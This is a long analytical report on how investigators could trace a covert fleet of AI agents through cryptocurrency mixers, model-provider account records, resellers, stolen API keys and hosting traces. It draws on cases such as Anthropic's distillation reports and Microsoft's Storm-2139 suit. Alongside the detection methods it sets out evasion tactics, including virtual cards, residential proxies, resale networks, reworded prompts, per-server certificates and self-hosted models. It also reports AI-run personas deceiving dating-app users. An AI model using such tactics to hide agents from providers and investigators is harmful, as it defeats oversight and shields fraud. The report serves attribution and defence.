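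Xing and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise bridge deposits from how the money moves and what the contract records, without a list of known bridges. It found 98.9% of the deposits in their test, with a precision of 98.4%. On bridges that weren't in the training data, average recall was still 97.2% but varied a lot from one set of bridges to another.

The researchers then used the classifier to examine 20 real laundering cases. It found all 11 uses of bridges that public reports had mentioned, plus 30 more that the researchers confirmed by hand. This helps close the gap that bridges leave in first-funder analysis. However, the method only detects money entering a bridge, so someone still has to trace where the money goes after it leaves.

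Services that swap one currency for another pose a similar problem, but they may not publish the recipient. *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* covered thirteen months of trading on one such service, ShapeShift, and followed users from one ledger to another by correlating transactions on both. Xing and colleagues classify this as a method that depends on a service's official records or data feeds. A service may stop publishing these, and the analyst then has to look for a payment of about the right value at about the right time. A busy service may make many such payments.

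### When the user is a fleet of agents

Most of these studies measured ordinary users or thieves, so we can only infer how their findings apply to a fleet of AI agents. Software doesn't get impatient or forget which address it used, and it can follow rules about timing and amounts that people often break. Methods that depend on carelessness would therefore probably work about as badly on a well-written fleet as they did on the thieves Fu and colleagues studied. But the same mistake can also be repeated in every agent. If all 200 agents had used the faulty Monero library and spent their coins as soon as they could, the bug would have exposed all of them.

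The fleet's bigger problem is the number of payments it needs. Agents that hold small balances need frequent top-ups, and a mixer hides a user well only if many others are using it. Cristodaro and colleagues counted 28,217 withdrawals from Tornado Cash's 0.1-ether pool on Ethereum between its launch and August 2024, an average of about 116 a week. If each of the 200 agents made one withdrawal a week and other users withdrew at that average rate, the fleet would account for nearly two thirds of the pool's withdrawals. An analyst would notice the increase even if they couldn't tell where the money came from.

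If the operator makes one large withdrawal and divides it among the agents, this adds little traffic to the pool, but all 200 agents then have the same first funder. The mixer hides where the operator's money came from, which may keep an analyst from naming the controller, but the analyst may still be able to group the agents by their shared funder.

Each new round of funding also gives the analyst another withdrawal to compare. Suppose timing leaves 100 of 1,000 depositors as candidates for one withdrawal, and a different list of 100 for another withdrawal by the same owner. If the lists are otherwise unrelated, about ten other depositors will appear on both. A third list would leave about one. This works only if the analyst already knows that the withdrawals share an owner, and if the owner keeps depositing from the same address or from addresses the analyst has linked.

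Fu and colleagues provide the best evidence that addresses can still be grouped when funds pass through a mixer. In the average theft, 90.1% of depositing addresses shared a funder with another depositing address in the same case, and 68.1% of withdrawing addresses shared a recipient with another withdrawing address. A third of a case's deposits came in its busiest hour. The thieves had avoided linking deposits to withdrawals, but the addresses on each side still showed signs of common control.

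The MixGuard system groups transactions using these patterns and doesn't need to match any deposit to its withdrawal. On cases it hadn't seen in training, 95.76% of the transactions it flagged were laundering. The groups were 98.40% pure, meaning they almost never mixed transactions from different cases, and the ten best groups together covered an average of 95.95% of a case. On data from January 2026, MixGuard found four incidents involving more than $15 million, which its developers then confirmed.

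These results may overstate how well tracing would work on a fleet of agents. The 27 cases come from public investigations, so they leave out thieves whose transactions nobody managed to connect. Stolen money also tends to arrive in large sums from a known place, whereas an operator's own money may look ordinary. And an operator who pays for resold model access off the ledger may have few payments on it to hide.

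### The law on mixers and privacy coins

In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash's contract addresses, which in effect barred Americans from using them. Wang and colleagues found that daily deposits fell by about 83%, so the remaining users had fewer new users to hide among. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after a federal appeals court ruled that the department had no power to block smart contracts that nobody can own or change.

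That decision didn't protect developers from prosecution. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. The two founders of Samourai Wallet, which offered a CoinJoin service, pleaded guilty to a similar unlicensed-business conspiracy that year and received prison sentences of five and four years. These cases concerned people who built or ran mixing services, and didn't make it a crime merely to use one.

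In October 2023, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, proposed requiring US financial institutions to record transactions they suspect involve both a mixer and a foreign jurisdiction, and to report them to the government. The rule would give investigators more records without banning mixers.

The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation goes further. From 10 July 2027, it will forbid banks and crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that let customers obscure their transactions, including through privacy coins. The ban doesn't cover people who hold coins in their own wallets.

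The EU ban could also deprive investigators of some evidence. Möser and colleagues assumed that an investigator tracing a Monero payment to a named person would have withdrawal records from an exchange that knew its customer's identity. If regulated exchanges stop handling Monero and the trade moves to places that don't check identities, those records will no longer exist.

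## Linking accounts and API keys at a model provider

An operator can keep the fleet's spending off public ledgers by paying for model access with an ordinary card, but the model provider then holds some of the best evidence. If all 200 agents use one account, the provider can link them directly because their requests are on the same bill. To pass for many customers, the operator has to open many accounts, and the provider can search those for matching details.

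### What the provider holds on each account

Microsoft described some of its own records in a lawsuit over stolen access to its Azure OpenAI Service. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), Azure customers must give an accurate name, location and contact details. Microsoft stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, organized by customer, but some approved customers can turn this storage off. An investigator who looks for these records two months after the activity will therefore probably find only the bills.

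Several kinds of record can link two accounts, but strangers' accounts can also match:

| Record | What a match may mean | Why strangers may match |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, phone number | One person opened both accounts | Colleagues share an email domain, and families share a phone |
| Card token | One card pays for both | An employer pays for several people |
| IP addresses | Both connect from one machine or office | Universities, mobile networks and VPNs put many people behind one address |
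| Device and request metadata | Both run on the same computer or software | Popular software sends the same values for everyone |
| Timing | One program drives both | Office hours and new model releases affect everyone |
| Prompts | Both use the same private instructions | People copy instructions from public templates |

### One card, many accounts

Online merchants usually have a payment processor handle card numbers and give them a token in place of each number. A token generated at random each time can't be used to link accounts. But some processors also compute a repeatable token from the card number, so the same card produces the same token whatever name the customer gives. Stripe calls its version a fingerprint. If two accounts have the same fingerprint, the model provider knows that both used the same card, without seeing the number.

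The processor has to use a secret key in this computation. A 16-digit card number starts with up to eight digits that identify the issuer and ends with a check digit calculated from the others, so someone who knew the issuer might have only ten million numbers to try. Without the key, the formula would be public, and a computer could run all of those numbers through it in seconds.

An operator can defeat the method with virtual cards, which are card numbers that a bank or payment company issues on demand. Each has its own token, even if one balance funds them all. As with Mastercard's agent tokens, only the issuer can link them. Stolen cards also have different tokens, and their records lead to different victims. Since processors typically compute different tokens for different merchants, two model providers can't find a shared card by comparing their lists.

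### Finding clusters in a graph

An analyst can combine the records in a graph with accounts on one side and attributes, such as cards and IP addresses, on the other. A line joins each account to every attribute it has used. Accounts connected by any path of lines form a cluster, and union-find can compute these clusters as it does for Bitcoin addresses.

Here are six invented accounts. Address N9 belongs to a VPN, and 3,000 of the provider's accounts have used it:

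| Account | Card token | IP address | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K1 | N1 | D1 |
| B | K1 | N2 | D2 |
| C | K2 | N2 | D3 |
| D | K3 | N9 | D3 |
| E | K4 | N9 | D4 |
| F | K5 | N9 | D5 |

A and B share a card, B and C share an address, and C and D share a device. This puts A and D in one cluster although they have nothing directly in common. If the analyst also follows the links through N9, the cluster grows to 3,003 accounts, nearly all of which belong to strangers. Ignoring N9 leaves A, B, C and D together and E and F on their own. E may still belong to the same operator, but the analyst can't establish that from these records.

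The smaller cluster could also be wrong. If B and C belong to flatmates who share an internet connection, N2 has joined two owners.

Setting a separate limit on how many accounts may share each kind of record would work better than using one limit for all of them. Another option is to weight each match by how rarely strangers share that kind of record. Sixty accounts on one personal card need an explanation, but the same number behind one IP address could easily belong to students in a shared residence.

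### Anthropic's report of February 2026

The best-known public case of account linking at a model provider concerns distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude and doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

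That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic said it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It gave these details for each laboratory:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Signs that accounts worked together | Signs that identified the laboratory |
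|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods, synchronised timing | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | None specified; hundreds of accounts of different types made coordination harder to see | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

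Anthropic mentioned shared payment methods only for DeepSeek, which generated about 1% of the exchanges. It didn't say whether this meant one card on several accounts or a looser link, such as cards from one issuer. Payment records may have helped in the other two cases, but the published evidence for those is of other kinds.

Anthropic thought the synchronised timing of DeepSeek's requests suggested load balancing, in which a program spreads requests over many accounts so that none reaches its limit. Independent customers have no reason to coordinate their requests like this. However, a company that resells access would use the same technique, so the timing shows that one program distributed the requests but not who wrote them.

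MiniMax's switch to the new model is also less conclusive than it looks, because many ordinary customers try a new model on its first day and Anthropic didn't say how many did so that time.

The metadata is the most important evidence for identifying the laboratories, but Anthropic didn't describe it. Coding software often sends file paths, which may contain the user's login name, so an employee could have identified themselves by accident. An outsider could also plant a false name in a path. Planted names are unlikely to explain three separate campaigns that also matched on infrastructure or other signs, but nobody outside Anthropic can rule them out.

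Outsiders also can't check how Anthropic decided that an account was fraudulent, how many accounts it wrongly included, or how many carried other people's traffic as well. Anthropic published no error rate or list of accounts. It competes with the three laboratories, and the same report uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips.

### Replies and later reports

None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. That same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google made similar complaints about Chinese companies.

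In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and three other companies in the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory adds official support to the accusations, but some of its dates don't fit. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. China's Commerce Ministry said the US accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

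Also in September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic attributed to Alibaba 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

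Alibaba's traffic came through two main pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. These remove three of the easiest links between accounts in the graph. Anthropic still banned the pool, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

### Resellers do for requests what mixers do for money

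Some accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst who assumed that each account had one user would have treated three rival companies as one. The accounts belonged to proxy services, which Chinese users call "transfer stations". These services buy or take model access and resell it to people the provider would refuse.

A reseller pools many customers' requests, much as a cryptocurrency mixer pools many users' deposits. In its February report, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and combined distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

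Suppose the fleet's 200 agents each send 100 requests a day through such a network, which assigns every request to an account at random. Each of the 20,000 accounts then carries an average of one request a day from the fleet. Even if the provider links all 20,000 accounts, it identifies only the reseller, because none of the accounts belongs to the fleet.

A reseller of API access has to pass on the text of each request, unlike a cryptocurrency mixer, which pays out coins that look alike. Agents that run the same code often send the same long instructions every time, so the provider can group requests by their text even when they come through different accounts. Anthropic described receiving variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. An operator could have a model reword each agent's instructions, but the agents would still be doing similar work.

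The September report describes a case much like the fleet. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fictitious personas on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio bought much of its access through Chinese resellers, and its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. According to Anthropic, no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

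Anthropic still traced the personas to one operator. The indicators it published include a US IP address through which the studio routed its requests, the studio's Google Cloud server, and its web domains. Anthropic banned throwaway organisations along with accounts that the studio's employees held directly. Reselling therefore doesn't protect an operator who sends everything through one proxy or lets staff use their own accounts. Anthropic didn't report which clue it found first, so it's unclear how easily it would have found a more careful studio.

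Prompts can also point to the wrong party. Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as those of its own model. Almost 300,000 requests arrived this way through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. One request came from an engineer building software for a large Chinese state-owned company, who had no way of knowing that Claude was involved. The engineer wrote the prompt, Moonshot decided where to send it, and a proxy network held the account. Someone who read only the prompt might have concluded that the state-owned company was evading Anthropic's rules.

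A laboratory may even own the reseller. Anthropic said that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax, and that the service sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. That choice of products is weak evidence that MiniMax owned the service, since any reseller in China might specialise in models that people there can't buy directly.

### How common is unofficial access?

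Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, which resell access to models in restricted regions without revealing where they get it. They began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of the 92 that used a commercial model's API, 21 had used a shadow API. They searched other code for the same web addresses and eventually found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them.

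Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Eleven used OneAPI or similar free software, which pools API keys, issues new keys to customers and distributes their requests among the pooled keys, so setting up a reseller requires little coding. Four services had closed by the time the study came out, and their customer records may be lost.

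The researchers also tested whether three of the services supplied the models they advertised. They sent questions whose answers tend to differ between models, and 11 of 24 model offerings failed the check. A customer may therefore pay for GPT-5 but get answers from another model, in which case OpenAI would have no record of the request to use for tracing.

The 23% rate among the first 92 papers applies to academics, many of them in China, and not to people who run covert fleets of agents. But it does show that many people use resellers for innocent reasons, such as living in a country the provider doesn't serve.

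Customers also buy from resellers because of the price. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports discounts of 70% to 90% on Claude. Resellers can afford these discounts because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk, split one subscription among several customers, substitute cheaper models and sell their customers' conversations to AI companies.

Those conversations could help an investigator. A reseller knows which customer sent each request, just as the operator of a custodial mixer knows which deposit paid for each withdrawal. Shadow APIs often take payment through personal Alipay or WeChat accounts, so a Chinese payment company may be able to name people whom the model provider can't.

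### When the bill leads to a victim

As with the keys exposed on Moltbook, a stolen API key can put a thief's requests on a stranger's bill. Programmers sometimes leave keys in published code or apps, and thieves use software to find them. Anthropic described a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist collected keys from public software packages and rotated requests among them so that each request blended in with the real owner's traffic.

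The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found a seller offering MONST3R-AI, a program that searches computers for weaknesses. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the buyer pastes in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the scans. A low limit might also keep an owner from noticing, although Bitsight didn't report whether buyers use it that way. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, which Bitsight couldn't verify.

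Because API keys can be stolen, the provider has to split accounts as well as merge them. If requests under one key suddenly come from another country, at different hours and about different subjects, the account probably has two users. If requests made with the keys of a dentist, a shipping company and a school all start coming from one rented server, one thief may be using all three keys, since these customers are unlikely to share a server. The provider first has to rule out software companies that run a service with their customers' own keys, because their traffic looks the same.

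### Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft noticed that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. It concluded that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. According to the Microsoft complaint, the group behind this gave its users a program called de3u. De3u sent each user's request to a proxy server, which added a stolen key and passed the request to Azure through a Cloudflare tunnel. Microsoft's billing records showed only the customers whose keys were stolen.

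Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. When the court unsealed the filings in January, members began speculating about each other's identities in online channels Microsoft was watching, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reproduces several of these messages. By late February, Microsoft had named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as developers of the tools. It said it had identified two more in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

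These are allegations in a civil complaint, and Microsoft doesn't say which piece of evidence identified each person. The complaint ties the named defendants to code repositories, web domains and proxy servers. This infrastructure, the court's powers and the quarrelling members were probably more useful for identifying them than the stolen keys' billing records.

Microsoft had much less success identifying the people who used the service. The amended complaint lists seven of them, four by online alias and three only by the country where they seem to live. An anonymous email to the lawyers claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users. The proxy software logged users' prompts, so a seized server might link many of them to what they made, but Microsoft would still need other records to learn their names.

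### Identity checks, separate keys and shared warnings

Providers have begun asking customers whose accounts look suspicious to verify their identity. Anthropic can require this when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, account types that fraudsters had often exploited.

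Resellers have adapted to these checks. Uren describes intermediaries who forge identity documents and, if that doesn't work, travel to poor countries to recruit people who will complete the verification in person. The provider then has the real name of someone who may never have used the account. Anthropic found one criminal group sending victims to a fake verification page that relayed the real check. When a victim passed the check, the criminals took over the verified session.

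Verification still makes a fleet more expensive. An operator who needs 200 verified accounts has to find 200 people or forge 200 identities, and using the same person for several accounts gives the provider another way to link them. The added cost is small for someone who needs only a few accounts. After Anthropic banned a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, its operator returned within days. The provider also has to protect the identity records from theft.

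A customer with 200 agents can give each its own API key under one account, then see which agent sent a request and cut off that agent alone. All the keys are billed to that account, so the agents are very easy to trace to one customer. A dishonest operator can avoid this by spreading the keys across different accounts. Resellers also issue their own keys, which the model provider never sees. Because thieves can steal keys, Microsoft advises customers with important applications to use its sign-in system, Entra ID, or at least to replace their keys regularly.

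Companies could help with fleets that spread their requests over several providers by sharing information with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft, according to yam News' *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI want companies to go further and compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and services that route requests to many models.

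The records that are easiest to share tend to go out of date quickly. A residential proxy's IP address may belong to an innocent household next week, and a warning about it could get that household's accounts suspended at three companies. Email addresses last longer, but a fleet can use a new one for every account. A customer whom Anthropic would ban may also be a legitimate customer elsewhere. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they sell access to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

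The agencies also advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied material is less useful. This makes false merges harder to correct. A wrongly banned customer will usually notice and can appeal, but one who gets slightly worse answers may never find out.

None of these measures applies to an operator who downloads a model and runs it without a provider. Bitsight found that forum members mentioned such models much more often over the seven months it studied, and that skilled criminals were moving towards them. They can run these models on rented servers.

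## Compute, hosting and network records

A billing account at a cloud host ties every server on it to one customer. If an operator spreads servers over several accounts, the host can look for shared payment cards and phone numbers, as a model provider can. Outsiders can't see the host's records, but servers also leave traces that anyone can look up.

### Traces that servers leave in public

Companies such as Censys and Shodan regularly try to connect to IP addresses across the whole internet, and they store the responses. An investigator can search these, along with public registers, for several kinds of trace:

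- Cloud hosts assign IP addresses from ranges registered in the host's own name. Servers rented together may get neighbouring addresses, but so may two strangers who sign up on the same afternoon.
- A domain registration shows which registrar sold the name and when. It often omits the buyer, because registrars have withheld most personal details since the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018.
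- A server fingerprint summarises how a server responds, including its software versions and the encryption options it offers. Two servers with the same fingerprint probably run the same software, but so may thousands of strangers' servers.
- A machine image is a saved disk from which a host can start any number of servers. If the operator leaves a secret key in the image, every server started from it will have that key.
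- A TLS certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the right website. It contains a public key, and the server must hold the matching private key.

Certificates can provide the strongest of these links. Anyone can copy a certificate, but a server can't use it to complete an encrypted connection without the matching private key, unless it passes the traffic to a machine that has the key. Two servers that use the same certificate therefore probably have the same administrator. The multi-input heuristic for Bitcoin similarly infers a common owner from the use of private keys.

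### Moving from one server to others

Suppose the shop with the fake review gives an investigator the IP address from its log. The investigator finds a server there, S1, and continues like this:

| Step | What the investigator looks up | What turns up | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stored scans of S1 from the day of the review | A login page with certificate C1, which the operator made | C1 is unusual enough to search for |
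| 2 | Other addresses that used C1 | S2 and S3 at the same host, and S4 at another | One party probably administers all four |
| 3 | Other certificates on these servers | S4 also uses C2, which covers two domains | The same party probably runs both websites |
| 4 | The two domain registrations | One registrar sold both, three minutes apart, and withholds the buyer's name | The websites are probably related, but the owner is still unknown |
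| 5 | A third certificate on S4, called C3 | 4,000 other servers at S4's host also use C3 | The host probably installed C3 |

C3 is the hosting company's certificate, which it puts on the control panel of every server it rents out. The private key belongs to the company, not its customers. If the investigator treated C3 like C1, the cluster would grow from four servers to 4,004, nearly all rented by unrelated customers.

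Content delivery networks such as Cloudflare cause the same problem. They receive visitors' requests for many websites and pass them on. One IP address may serve thousands of unrelated domains, and one certificate may cover several customers. The network may also hide the address of a website's real server.

Servers that share a rare certificate may still have different operators. Some programs come with a ready-made certificate and private key, so everyone who installs the program without changing them uses the same pair. If few people use the program, that certificate may appear on only a few servers. An investigator can check for this by installing the program and comparing its certificate with the one on the servers.

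Dates also matter, because IP addresses change hands. A scan from a month after the review might describe someone else's server.

Certificates are free and software can get a different one for each server, so careful operators can easily avoid certificate links. The fifty browsing agents may not need certificates, because they visit other people's websites and don't have to accept incoming connections. A search by certificate is therefore more likely to find the operator's control panel than the agents.

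### Following spam to the bank

Even when investigators find a server or domain, its owner can usually replace it cheaply. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) measured how much harder it was for spammers to replace their banks.

Researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, then visited the sites and grouped them by the content of their pages. Most of the shops they found belonged to affiliate programmes, which supplied the website and handled payment while spammers brought in customers for a commission. The researchers placed more than 100 orders, using a different prepaid Visa card for each. The card issuer gave them the settlement records, which showed the bank that had accepted each payment for the shop.

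| Resource | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar sold almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider hosted just over 10% of the web servers | As little as $30 a month from hosts that resist takedown requests |
| Merchant banks | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks of checks, plus setup fees |

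The researchers kept ordering for four months after the study. Many programmes still used the same bank, most of the others moved to one already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

The 95% figure is an indirect estimate. Levchenko and colleagues had bank details for only 76 purchases, and assumed that each brand used the same bank on all its websites. They also weighted each brand by the amount of spam advertising it, so the figure measures the banks' share of spam advertising, which may differ from their share of sales. But three banks have such a large share that these assumptions probably don't change the main finding.

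Sharing a scarce resource is poor evidence of a common owner. Azerigazbank, a bank in Azerbaijan, handled payments for six affiliate programmes, so clustering websites by bank would have merged all six. The researchers told the programmes apart by other signs, such as page designs, order numbers and customer emails. Investigators are usually advised to trace the scarcest resource, since a business can't easily do without it or replace it. This helps them find someone with useful records, such as the bank, which would have had a separate merchant account for each programme or for the payment company acting for it.

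### What is scarce for a fleet of agents?

Spammers needed banks because their customers paid by card. The fleet's operator has a similar need if they want to turn the trading agents' profits into ordinary money, so an exchange is the obvious place to look for them. The agents that post or write reviews may never receive a payment, in which case investigators can trace only the operator's purchases.

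Most of what these agents buy is easy to replace. They can do without domains, a small server costs a few dollars a month, and proxy sellers offer home IP addresses in bulk. Only a few companies sell the most capable models, but an operator can buy access through a reseller or download a somewhat weaker model.

Running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, doesn't necessarily take much hardware either. If each of the 200 agents makes 100 requests a day and each answer is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the model has to produce about 230 tokens a second. A single rented server with eight data-centre chips could probably do this with many such models.

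Verified identities are probably the scarcest thing a fleet of AI agents needs. Most compute sellers don't check their customers' identities thoroughly, so several governments and researchers have proposed requiring thorough checks.

### Identity checks for people who rent compute

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that US hosts verify anyone who uses enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. It suggested a threshold starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Hosts already bill by the chip-hour, so they could convert a customer's bill into a total number of operations. They could also set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

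Egan and Heim's scheme wouldn't affect the fleet. If the fleet's eight-chip server costs $20 an hour, the operator would spend about $175,000 a year and take 285 years to reach $50 million. Egan and Heim set a high threshold to spare ordinary customers, and they excluded running finished models. But they also suggested adding light checks on all cloud customers, which could cover the fleet.

Any threshold also gives customers a reason to split their purchases. Egan and Heim note that people did this after US banks had to report transactions above $10,000. A compute provider would have to recognise one customer posing as several, which is the same problem as finding a fleet of agents. Hosts might also need to compare customer records with their competitors, which antitrust law may restrict.

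In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a broader plan, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have made US cloud hosts collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and the IP addresses used to manage the account. The plan had no minimum size and covered small virtual servers and proxy services, but not domain registration, so it would have applied to most of what the fleet rents.

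Hosts would have had to verify only foreign customers and the foreign owners behind companies. An operator could therefore claim to be American and give a false name that the host had no duty to check. The department asked for comments on whether the required information would let hosts tell foreign customers from American ones. The plan would also have required foreign resellers to identify their own customers, which might have blocked one of the easiest ways to avoid the checks.

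The i2Coalition (2024), a hosting industry trade group, objected, warning of harm to companies across the internet and to users who value their privacy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that good security practices and programmes to deter abuse would work better than identity checks. Some respondents to an earlier consultation had said that malicious customers would know how to get around the checks, and resellers of Claude have since got around similar checks.

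### What became law

The 2024 plan was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The plan was based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the one behind its AI training reports in January 2025. The other, which he signed in 2021, is the basis for its identity checks.

A more recent US rule, published on 15 January in the Federal Register (2026), sets conditions for licences to export certain AI chips to China and Macau. The buyer must have strict KYC procedures to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely. If the buyer plans to rent out the computing power, the exporter must also name intended remote users in certain countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These records could help trace someone who rents such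 chips, but most agent fleets can run on other hardware.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted chips as it controls their export. The department doesn't currently treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), which reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging its passage in late June.

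On 26 June, two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would allow but not require cloud hosts to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Neither bill is mainly about ordinary customers who rent small servers under several names.

India has a rule that fits the fleet much better. In April 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In (2022), ordered data centres, cloud hosts, virtual server companies and VPN providers to record customers' validated names, the IP addresses they use and their purpose for renting, and to keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The Internet Society (2022) notes that the order also covers customers' ownership patterns, which could show that several companies have one owner.

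Indian police could use such records to trace an IP address long after the fleet has stopped using it. But an operator can rent servers in another country, and several large VPN companies removed their servers from India rather than keep the records. A national rule therefore helps most when the operator needs something that only hosts in that country can supply.

### What a host can infer without reading the data

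A host may know its customer's name but have little idea what the customer is doing. It does know the type and number of chips, how they are connected and how many hours they run, because it needs these details to fill and bill the order. Egan and Heim suggest using them to distinguish training a model from inference, which means running a finished one. Training a very large model usually takes thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, whereas running a model for the fleet's 200 agents might take eight chips.

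The host can't always check its guess. Contracts commonly forbid it to look at customers' data, and some hosts offer "confidential computing", which encrypts the data even while the chips are using it. Egan and Heim note that inference, like training, can require a lot of computing power, so heavy use alone doesn't reveal the purpose. They propose further research on whether network traffic could help distinguish training from inference.

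Network traffic may be more useful for finding agents that rely on an outside model. A host can see which addresses its servers contact, when, and how much data they exchange. An agent's server might send a few kilobytes to a model provider, wait several seconds for the answer, contact a shopping site, and repeat this all day. The host could recognise this pattern without decrypting the traffic, but a legitimate price-comparison service would produce the same pattern.

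Traffic can also link accounts. Suppose fifty small servers, each belonging to a different customer, contact the same little-known address every minute. If they all stop work seconds after that address sends them a message, someone probably controls them all through it. This would be stronger evidence than a shared card or certificate, but the host would first have to rule out a commercial agent platform. Servers belonging to such a platform's customers might also check in with one address and stop together when the platform fails.

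### Machines outside the ordinary cloud

An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has no model provider or cloud host that could keep records of them. The shop that receives the review still sees an IP address, and all 200 agents would seem to come from one household, so the operator would probably route the agents' traffic through proxies. The proxy seller would then have the most useful records. There may also be records of the model download or the chip purchase, but many other people will have downloaded the same model.

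Some online markets let people rent out gaming computers and other spare hardware. If an agent connects to websites directly from such a machine, its IP address may lead to the home of an owner who may know only that a stranger paid to use the graphics card. The market's operator knows which customer rented which machine, and can link the fleet's rentals if they came from one account. An owner with full control of the machine might also be able to inspect what the customer ran on it, which large cloud hosts normally promise not to do.

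Paying for compute in cryptocurrency removes the card record but can make the rental more public. Akash, a compute market with its own blockchain, publicly records which address leased from which supplier, whereas outsiders can't see an ordinary cloud customer's leases. Anyone can group an operator's leases if they all use one address, and separate addresses may still have been first funded by the same source.

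Stolen computing power, like a stolen API key, leads investigators to the victim. Hacked computers have long been cheap. Levchenko and colleagues put the price at roughly $200 per thousand in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia. Most home computers can't run a large model, but they can relay an agent's traffic or run the software that calls a model elsewhere.

The owner of a hacked computer can be a great help to investigators by letting them examine everything on it, whereas a cloud host has to respect its customer's privacy. The spam researchers ran captured copies of the spammers' malware and recorded the web addresses it sent out. Captured agent software might similarly reveal the fleet's instructions, its API keys and the address of the server that controls it.

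### Agents that get their own compute

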